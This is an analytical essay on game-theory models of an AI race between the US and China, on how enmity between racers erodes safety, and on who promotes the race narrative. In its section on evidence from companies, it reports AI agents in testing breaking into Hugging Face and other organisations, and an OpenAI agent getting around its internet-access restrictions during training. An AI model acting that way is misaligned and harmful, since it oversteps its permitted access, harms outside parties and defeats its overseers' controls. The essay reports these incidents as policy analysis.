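In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They examine what else follows if people who want the United States to race are right that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

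The advantage would be decisive only if the technology improved very suddenly, because otherwise rivals could keep up, steal it or intervene. It would also have to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. But when a system improves that fast, its makers have little time to check whether their methods of controlling it still work. A system that could overpower any army could also overpower that of the country that built it. So the stronger the case for wanting superintelligence first, the more dangerous it would be to lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that a race could provoke the losing side to attack, and that even a successful project would give a few people at home enough power to end American democracy.

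If these dangers are serious, winning a race is worse than mutual restraint, and its payoff in the table is 3 rather than 5. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. The other two payoffs in their published table seem to be swapped, because as printed they would make restraint the best choice even against a racer, which contradicts their text. With them corrected, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same.

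That test is far easier to meet than two in three, but it depends on the numbers they chose. They also give an example with the opposite result. In their example, an American government on the verge of superintelligence sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it if America builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. The government considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction, so it takes the smaller risk and builds.

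If the estimate for China were 5 per cent, the same government would hold back. In this example, an adversary image affects both how likely the government thinks China is to go ahead and whether it thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction. The estimate of losing control depends on engineering, and someone could revise it without changing their view of China.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a way to calculate when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. If the rival has stopped, a government that builds superintelligence anyway gains W if it keeps control and suffers a disaster of size D if it does not. If it also stops, it gets nothing. Building therefore looks attractive only if the chance of disaster is below W/(W + D), and above that threshold the race is an assurance game. The threshold is 50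 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad.

This formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to China, because a government that has stopped is in no danger of losing to a rival that has also stopped. But the fear of losing still affects how much trust the government needs. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, winning is worth 1 and disaster is worth −9. If losing to the rival is worth −1, the government should hold back when it is more than 44 per cent sure that the rival will too. If losing is worth −5, it needs to be 71 per cent sure. The governments' beliefs about loss of control therefore determine which game they are playing, but whether they can reach the better outcome depends on what they believe about each other.

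Policymakers may not believe in the danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, but neither of them runs a government. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers want, and they think policymakers are likely to dismiss the subject as science fiction. An official who dismisses it has no reason to see an assurance game, and could still want to race even if he respected and trusted the Chinese government.

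### Stopping and slowing down

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a less hopeful result with a different model. Two countries choose between developing AGI at a baseline speed and accelerating, which means taking less care over risks. One country always gets there first and receives a benefit, A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of being first.

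Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is smaller, mutual caution can last.

Suppose that x is 0.25, A is 10 and c is 1.5. If B is 6, because the loser would share in most of the benefits, a country that accelerates gains 1 and loses 1.5, so caution is possible. If the country decides that its rival would share little after winning, and lowers B to 2, accelerating gains it 2 and still loses it only 1.5, so caution is no longer possible. Here, unlike in the LessWrong model, a country's image of its rival can change the game itself.

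The models reach different conclusions because restraint means something different in each. In the LessWrong post, it means that nobody builds superintelligence, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries build AGI more slowly and one of them still loses. An agreement to slow down therefore leaves each side afraid of the other, while an agreement to stop would remove much of the reason for that fear, as long as both sides complied. But stopping is a much bigger commitment for a government, so slowing down is presumably easier to agree on.

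Countries make such choices over years, which in many games helps them cooperate because each can punish the other later for cheating. AGI may weaken this incentive because its arrival ends the game. In a version of the game where the two countries collect smaller returns from AI while they wait, Abraham and colleagues find that caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and when careful development brings higher returns in the meantime. If both governments came to think AGI was a year away, cooperation that had worked for a decade could fail.

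*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Possible new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first all make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten everyone. His models differ considerably from the others, but in all of them cooperation requires a shared danger large enough to make winning unattractive.

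### How a suspicious observer learns

A government can change its estimate of a rival by watching what the rival does. Suppose US officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that China's intentions are benign, or odds of 3 to 7. China then makes a conciliatory move that a benign government would be three times as likely to make as a hostile one. By Bayes' rule, the officials should multiply the odds by three, which gives 9 to 7, or 56 per cent. A second such move would raise the odds to 27 to 7, or 79 per cent.

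Suppose Washington would restrain itself only if it were more than two-thirds confident that China is benign, and that a benign China would certainly hold back. Washington would then keep racing after seeing China hold back once, but would stop after seeing it hold back twice.

Suppose instead that Washington suspects a trick and treats each move as only 1.2 times as likely to come from a benign government as from a hostile one. After both moves, it puts the probability that China is benign at 38 per cent and continues to race. China would have to make nine such moves in all to raise that probability above two-thirds. It might give up long before then, or conclude that its moves had been a mistake.

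Washington may not discount bad news in the same way. Suppose that China then does something a hostile government would be three times as likely to do, and Washington gives it full weight. The suspicious estimate falls to 17 per cent, well below where it began, even though two of China's three acts were friendly. An observer who weighed all three properly would be at 56 per cent. Dulles, who attributed better Soviet behaviour to weakness, would hardly have changed his estimate.

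The right number could also be 1.2. Agreeing to a dialogue commits a government to little, so a hostile one might do it almost as readily as a benign one. Multiplying by three twice also assumes that the moves are separate pieces of evidence, but a government that was only pretending would probably make both. A sceptic needs to explain why a hostile rival would have acted the same way and say what it would not have done. Kot points out that if a state sends highly credible signals of cooperative intent, continuing to compete aggressively with it can be irrational, though the dispute is usually over which signals are credible.

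Washington may still race even if it learns correctly. Suppose it comes to believe that China is 79 per cent likely to be benign, but thinks that a benign China would restrain itself only four times in five because China is unsure about Washington. If a hostile China would never restrain itself, the chance of Chinese restraint is about 64 per cent. Washington races because this is just below the two-thirds chance it needs to hold back.

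### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued that two conditions decide how severe a security dilemma is. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. The other is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Together they give four situations:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | The most dangerous case: protecting oneself means threatening others | States still alarm each other, but can usually be safe without racing |
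| **Weapons look different** | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but aggression is tempting | The safest case |

In the assurance game, a state that holds back while its rival races loses more when attackers have the advantage. States also learn about each other's intentions more slowly when peaceful and hostile states build similar weapons. Seeing a rival build such weapons is weak evidence, so even an unbiased observer should barely change its estimate of the odds that the rival is hostile.

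A greater advantage for attackers may not always leave states worse off. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks with little spending on arms. As the advantage shifts to attackers, the states' welfare falls and then rises again. This theoretical result has not been tested on AI, but it is a reason not to assume that every shift towards offence is equally harmful.

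Nobody knows whether AI will favour attack or defence. Some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues discuss expect it to help attackers, for instance by designing biological weapons or finding the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. Others, such as Fearon, disagree. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

AI capabilities are also hard to measure. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not AI models, which are files, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers, and both sides could go to war expecting to win.

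Classifying AI may be harder still. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or simulate a nuclear explosion, and a general-purpose model can do office work for a company and plan operations for an army. Kot argues that the country matters as much as the technology. If a government can give companies orders, or if its civilian and military industries depend on each other, other countries can't be sure that a civilian system will stay civilian.

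Kot applies this to American export controls since the 1990s. Washington used to approve sales for civilian purposes and refuse those that would directly strengthen China's armed forces. As Beijing brought companies and the military closer together, American officials lost confidence that they could tell the two kinds of sale apart and moved to restrictions on the whole country. The October 2022 chip controls followed this logic. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China", while a semiconductor expert told The New York Times that five years earlier he would have considered such rules an act of war.

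Scholars disagree about whether the controls are defensive, because they protect American technology, or offensive, because they damage a Chinese industry. Kot studied only how Americans saw China, and a single case can't show that the theory works elsewhere. A Chinese analyst could presumably apply the same test to American AI companies that sell to the Pentagon.

Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general is too hard to classify for arms control, but they make an exception for superintelligence. A project to build it would need enormous data centres that others could see, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because nobody has it. The point about visibility is stronger, although Katzke and Futerman concede that cheaper or more dispersed training would weaken it. The separation from civilian AI is more doubtful, because companies that say they are aiming for superintelligence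 also sell their models to ordinary customers. A foreign government would therefore have to decide at what point a commercial product becomes a strategic project.

### Companies and unequal rivals

In most of these models, each country acts as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, but in the United States private companies build the leading systems. A president who wanted restraint would have to impose it on them. If that failed, Chinese leaders would see American AI advancing at full speed and might reasonably conclude that the president had never wanted restraint.

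Companies' interests also differ from those of governments. Kot reports the argument that entrepreneurs who profit from selling AI to armed forces largely drive the competition, but finds the evidence still anecdotal. If winning would give a small group inside a government control over everyone else in the country, as Katzke and Futerman fear, that group might want to compete even when the country as a whole would lose by racing.

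Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same chance of winning and see the same risks. Suppose instead that one country has a 90 per cent chance of winning a race, and that winning is worth 1, losing −1, disaster −9 and a joint halt 0. If the chance of disaster is 2 per cent, the leader expects to gain 0.6 from racing, so it prefers a race to a halt. Its rival expects to lose almost 1 and would much rather stop. If the rival then offered talks, it would be sincere, but the leader could still suspect, with some reason, that the rival was trying to avoid defeat. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, both countries expect to lose by racing, so the leader has a reason to accept the offer.

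The two may also disagree about the risk. With the same payoffs, a government that puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent would want to build superintelligence even if its rival had stopped, while one that puts it at 20 per cent would not. The cautious government would then be right to distrust the other, even if the other bore it no ill will. Persuading its rival of the risk might remove the danger, but learning more about the rival's intentions would not.

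## How hostility between racers lowers safety

A competitor that has decided to race must still decide how carefully to race, and hostility can affect that decision too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known account of how this happens, using a short model.

### The enmity model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

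A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, which is how bad the team thinks a rival's safe victory would be. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − d. Its own AI would then work with a probability of almost s − d, so that is roughly what overtaking is worth. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what the leader's success is worth to the follower. The follower therefore stays behind if:

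s(1 − e) ≥ s − d

This simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = d/e, or s = 1 if d/e is more than 1.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.25, it can maintain 80 per cent safety without being overtaken. If it tried 90 per cent, the follower would overtake, because its expected payoff would be nearly 0.7 from overtaking and 0.675 from staying behind. If enmity is 1, the follower gains nothing from the leader's success and will take almost any risk to win. The leader can then maintain only 20 per cent safety, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent, although neither team's skill has changed.

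Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but this calculation uses only the follower's. An American company with a narrow lead might cut its precautions because Chinese leaders dreaded an American victory, even if Americans felt no hostility towards China. It would also cut them if it believed, even wrongly, that Chinese leaders felt this way. A leader that takes the follower's enmity to be 1 when it is really 0.25 chooses 20 per cent safety when it could have had 80 per cent.

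Enmity in this model also depends on more than hostility, because e is how much worse losing is than winning, divided by how much worse a disaster is than winning. Suppose a government values winning at 10, losing at 0 and a disaster at −10. Losing is 10 worse than winning and a disaster is 20 worse, so e is 0.5. If scientists persuade the government to value a disaster at −90, e falls to 0.1, although the government is as hostile to its rival as before. Enmity also depends on the technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks over a new fighter jet, because the loser would be only slightly worse off than the winner.

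### Why more knowledge and more teams can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If µ is 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

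| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

If two teams don't know how capable either of them is, each has an even chance of winning as far as it can tell. Taking slightly more risk gains a team little and might ruin a victory it would have won anyway. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose by gambling. If two teams learn that they are closely matched, each knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, so they keep cutting safety further to get ahead of each other.

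Adding teams usually raises the danger, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so gives up less by taking risks, and because the best two teams are likely to be closer together. But when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the danger because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win. Teams that know everyone's capabilities are usually less safe than teams that know only their own, but they can be safer when enmity and the importance of skill (µ) are both low.

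### What later models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, which matters less as the "decisiveness" of the race rises. At a decisiveness of 1, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52 per cent chance of winning. At 20, it has an 88 per cent chance. Without luck, their model gives the same d/e as before. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a team's chances less, and the danger usually falls.

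Luck also changes how knowledge of capabilities affects risk. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, a race is riskier when both sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, but only above a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, openness makes the race safer. Two governments might therefore lower the risk by revealing their progress while nobody knows which research will work, but raise it by doing so near the end, when both can see what it takes to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype can lower safety if it persuades governments that a little extra speed will decide the race.

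*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes a different argument for openness. In its model, two companies continually adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If either gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low enough, both race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety catches up. In between, either outcome is possible. Pauses are harder to sustain if the companies can hide new systems until release, because a company that breaks a pause can then build a longer lead before its rival responds.

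The two results about knowledge differ because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so a team can't respond when it sees a rival speed up. Since companies and governments can respond, Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to an agreed pause. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China.

In the original model, the danger at any given degree of enmity is greatest when the teams are level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let states wait until they understand a technology before using it, and find that being level can be safer. A moderately hostile state that is behind waits, but a very hostile one that is close behind gambles on a technology it does not yet understand, and becomes more cautious if it catches up. If that is right, controls that keep China just behind the United States could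 be more dangerous than either parity or a lead too long to overcome, though whether a long lead would leave more time for safety is a separate question. Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger, because states may start using a version they had avoided as too risky.

Racers can also neglect safety without enmity. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han and colleagues model developers as a population in which successful strategies spread. Safe developers pay for precautions, while unsafe ones work faster and bear the risk of an accident themselves. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), adds a chance that customers discover a developer is unsafe and refuse its products. Without that chance, an unsafe developer that works twice as fast as a safe one would take two-thirds of the market. If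 it has an even chance of being discovered, its average share falls to one-third.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares how people and AI language models play a related game. Unsafe play moves a company forward by 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, and any penalty comes only after the race. The language models chose more extreme strategies than people did, so they may be poor substitutes for people in experiments about races.

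The effect of hostility on safety depends heavily on how bad a government considers a disaster. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Each country then chooses less safety than would be best for both. But this measure of security leaves out the harm from a disaster, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure by that measure, however friendly its rival is.

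Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the opposite choice and treat disaster as far worse than defeat. They put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent and find, like Katzke and Futerman, that both countries can have reason to hold back. But in some of their cases, only the leader pauses, because it fears disaster and expects to win anyway. The follower sees a chance to overtake, and races. The leader is the more careful country in these cases, so if the follower gets ahead, the winner may be more reckless.

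Nearly all these models assume that safety slows a developer down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also assumes this, and defines racing partly as a willingness to give up some safety for advantage. If precautions didn't slow developers down, even hostile rivals would have no reason to skip them. Some precautions probably benefit the developer overall, such as tests that catch faults before customers do. But it is harder to hold back a finished model for months of further tests and still win.

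### Evidence from governments and companies

If the enmity model is right, competitors should cut precautions when they fear a rival will win, and cut them most when their lead is small. American politics offers some support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended by warning that the United States could otherwise lose to China. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

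Abiri argues that a lead gained by dropping safeguards would soon disappear, because the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He adds that clear rules can attract investment, and that weaker oversight would help people who want to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a shrinking lead puts the most pressure on safety. So even if Abiri is right that cutting safeguards is a mistake, governments could feel more tempted to do it as China catches up.

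However, the arguments people give for deregulation are weak evidence of their motives. A company that dislikes regulation has a reason to mention China whether or not it fears China, and Abiri himself thinks the argument survives because it serves powerful interests. The ban on state regulation also failed to become law, so the argument did not persuade everyone. Removing a rule lowers safety only if the rule made companies do something useful that they would not have done otherwise.

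Anthropic gave a clearer example in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what the formula d/e predicts, since the company's caution now depends on the size of its lead.

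The policy change concerned a promise, though, and later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI acted more cautiously than the new wording required. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. OpenAI then stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, halted its external cybersecurity evaluations. It also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

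In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would suspend other training of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models*, 2026). It also shelved the public release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so OpenAI was holding back while a close competitor moved ahead.

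A simple race to the bottom cannot explain these decisions. The companies were closely matched and risked losing customers and investors by delaying, yet they paused work when no law required them to. But the pauses were partial, came after accidents, and lasted weeks rather than years. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. The pauses are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that competition always overrides caution than against the claim that competition reduces it.

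Several of the later models could explain the pauses. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause, and customers and regulators might well have punished a company that carried on as before. Being found out has this effect in Han and colleagues' work. The accidents may also have convinced managers that the danger was greater than they had thought, and Fudenberg and Koh expect a company to pause out of self-interest in that case. The public evidence doesn't distinguish these explanations from a sincere concern for safety, and all of them could be true.

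### Foreign and domestic rivals

None of these pauses depended on a Chinese promise to pause too. Anthropic's new condition applies to any competitor, and Anthropic's closest competitors, such as OpenAI, are American. Much of what people call racing with China could therefore be a race between American companies.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how much of a race might occur without a foreign enemy. He models three companies that want commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. When they compete, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the computing power each puts into research would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow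 down only partly, so its restraint achieves much less.

These numbers illustrate the argument but do not measure the real race. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed. His model can therefore show that domestic competition is enough to produce a fast race, but not that it is the main cause of the present one.

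The enmity model suggests how domestic and foreign rivalry might combine. Suppose an American company leads its nearest American rival by 0.05 and a Chinese rival by 0.2. The American rival's enmity is 0.25, because it would lose money but still live in the same country under the same laws. The Chinese rival's is 1. Either rival alone would limit the leader to 20 per cent safety, the American because it is close and the Chinese because it is hostile. Improving relations with China or merging the two American companies would therefore not make the leader any safer on its own, because the other rival would still impose the same limit.

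How hostile the real racers are to each other, and how far ahead any of them is, are unknown, so nobody can say which rival matters more. But the remedies differ, because the American government could limit every American company by law and cannot do this to companies in China. In September 2026 six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, and in his model it does not slow the race.

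Fear of China gives Washington a reason to keep American AI companies free of binding limits, since Chinese companies would not be subject to them. A hostile picture of China may lower safety mainly by discouraging a law that could restrain American companies from racing each other, although a government that disliked regulation might refuse to pass one anyway.

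## Who spreads the story of an AI race, and who believes it

People who oppose binding rules for American AI companies often say that such rules would let China win the AI race. Officials, companies and investors have told versions of this story since 2017, usually while asking the government for something. American politicians have learned much of what they believe about China's AI ambitions from people who benefit from that belief, though the story may still be true.

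### How the story spread

China's July 2017 plan to lead the world in AI gave Americans something specific to cite. Soon afterwards, a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in the same year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

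Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), used the story to argue against regulation in 2018. Senators had summoned him after a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

Government commissions then gave the story official standing. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among those behind the chip controls of October 2022. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, policymakers at first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, but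 in this period came to worry mainly about China.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the most ambitious proposal, asking Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). It also recommended long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress had created the commission to look for risks in the relationship with China, so its members had good reason to take a possible Chinese AGI project seriously. The proposal did not bind Congress, but companies could cite it as the position of an official body when they asked for support.

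By 2025, both major US parties were telling the story of an AI race. In his farewell address that January, Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in AI. In May, at a Senate hearing that Abiri cites, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

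The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) criticises the plan for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. The plan mentions China only twice, according to International Intrigue's world affairs newsletter *Ready, set, code*. Most of the plan's measures concern American companies, and a government seeking economic growth might have chosen many of them even without a rival.

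Trump repeated the message in 2026. In March he told a White House meeting on energy that the United States was leading everybody in AI "by a lot", and his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the leading nation in AI would become the leading military power (National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*). In July, Trump said that AI would matter more in the long run than the internet and that the country had to stay ahead of China (IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). Zuckerberg also stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" in an August essay.

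AI companies had spent years telling Washington that it must not slow down. In September some of their leaders changed their minds, but President Trump did not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that when Trump was asked about this the next day, he said that the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins".

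Later that month Trump said that the race would have only a winner and a loser, and questioned whether anyone could come second. He did not say when the race would end or how anyone would know who had won. This account comes from *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, so his remarks evidently reached an audience abroad. Chinese officials who took him literally would conclude that he preferred victory to mutual restraint, in which case Chinese restraint would gain them nothing.

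### What people gain by telling it

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was "an open secret" in Washington that almost any proposal can succeed if its backers connect it with China. The requests differ a good deal between speakers. The table lists requests from Transformer's account, with the most obvious benefit to each speaker in the last column.

| Who | What they said competition with China required | What they could gain |
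|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to armed forces | More military spending on AI | Contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale AI |
| OpenAI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules | Computing power, customers and training data |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Rejecting SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests | Fewer duties for AI companies |
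| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips | Chinese competitors with less computing power |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chips | Chinese customers |

Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD drew different conclusions from the race with China. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in September 2025 that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". AMD's head, Lisa Su, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted the rest of the world to build on American technology. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports both views and adds that the Trump administration planned to take 15 per cent of the revenue from chip sales to China, which would give the government a financial stake too.

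Officials also disagreed about what the race was for. Several of Biden's advisers thought that AGI was close and that whoever built it first might dominate the world, so they tried to deny China the chips. Transformer quotes Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissing the idea that AGI would arrive soon as a harmful distraction that events had more or less disproved. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which made selling abroad a way to win. Both administrations spoke of a race with China, but under Biden the goal was to invent a technology, while under Trump it was market share. Because "race" can mean either, people who disagree about the technology can support the same slogan.

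Investors can profit more directly. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he urged the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and electricity to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund of the same name, which invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund gave him a financial interest in the story, but he may still have believed it, since someone who sincerely expects a boom in data centres would naturally invest in it.

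The press usually spreads the story by asking who is ahead. *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the US and China* (2026), an essay by the investment bank Goldman Sachs in TIME, warns that asking who will win "may simplify more than it clarifies", though its own title calls the competition a race. Companies also pay to publicize the story. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads in 2025 saying the United States had to protect its lead from China. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

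People can also use the story against those who want to talk to China. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on AI risk with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers who asked for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Anyone who believes this will treat an American's support for an agreement as evidence that the agreement helps China.

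The story of an AI race could stop benefiting AI companies. If AI determines which nation dominates, a government has good reason to control the companies that make it. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) warns that talk of a race encourages Washington to shut foreigners out of the market, and even to review and license American AI. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, notes that the government told many physicists to comply or step aside during the Manhattan Project and the Cold War.

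### The critics and their evidence

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned about such language before most of these campaigns began. They argued that both a real race and mere talk of one could encourage developers to skimp on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They asked researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation instead. Their argument was conceptual, and they did not measure how far talk had changed anyone's behaviour. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced its ambitions.

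In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh later compared the rhetoric of the race with China's public record. He reached the stronger conclusion that the story of China racing to reach superintelligence and dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He called it a fiction that could come true if China started to believe it.

China does have ambitions in AI, and Xi told the Communist Party leadership in 2018 that the country should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the narrower claim that Beijing has been trying to win a race to superintelligence. He accepts, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that the technology could one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. If he is right about both points, American officials could be wrong about what China is doing now and still have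 reason to worry about what it might do later.

In a study dated 28 April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues examined technology companies and their allies as "power brokers" in the rivalry. They traced what companies said about China in advertisements, policy papers and testimony to Congress, and which policies they wanted. Transformer's article, by one of the four, draws on this research and also describes how people move between companies, think tanks and government. Michael Kratsios, for example, had been a managing director at Scale AI before Trump gave him a senior technology post.

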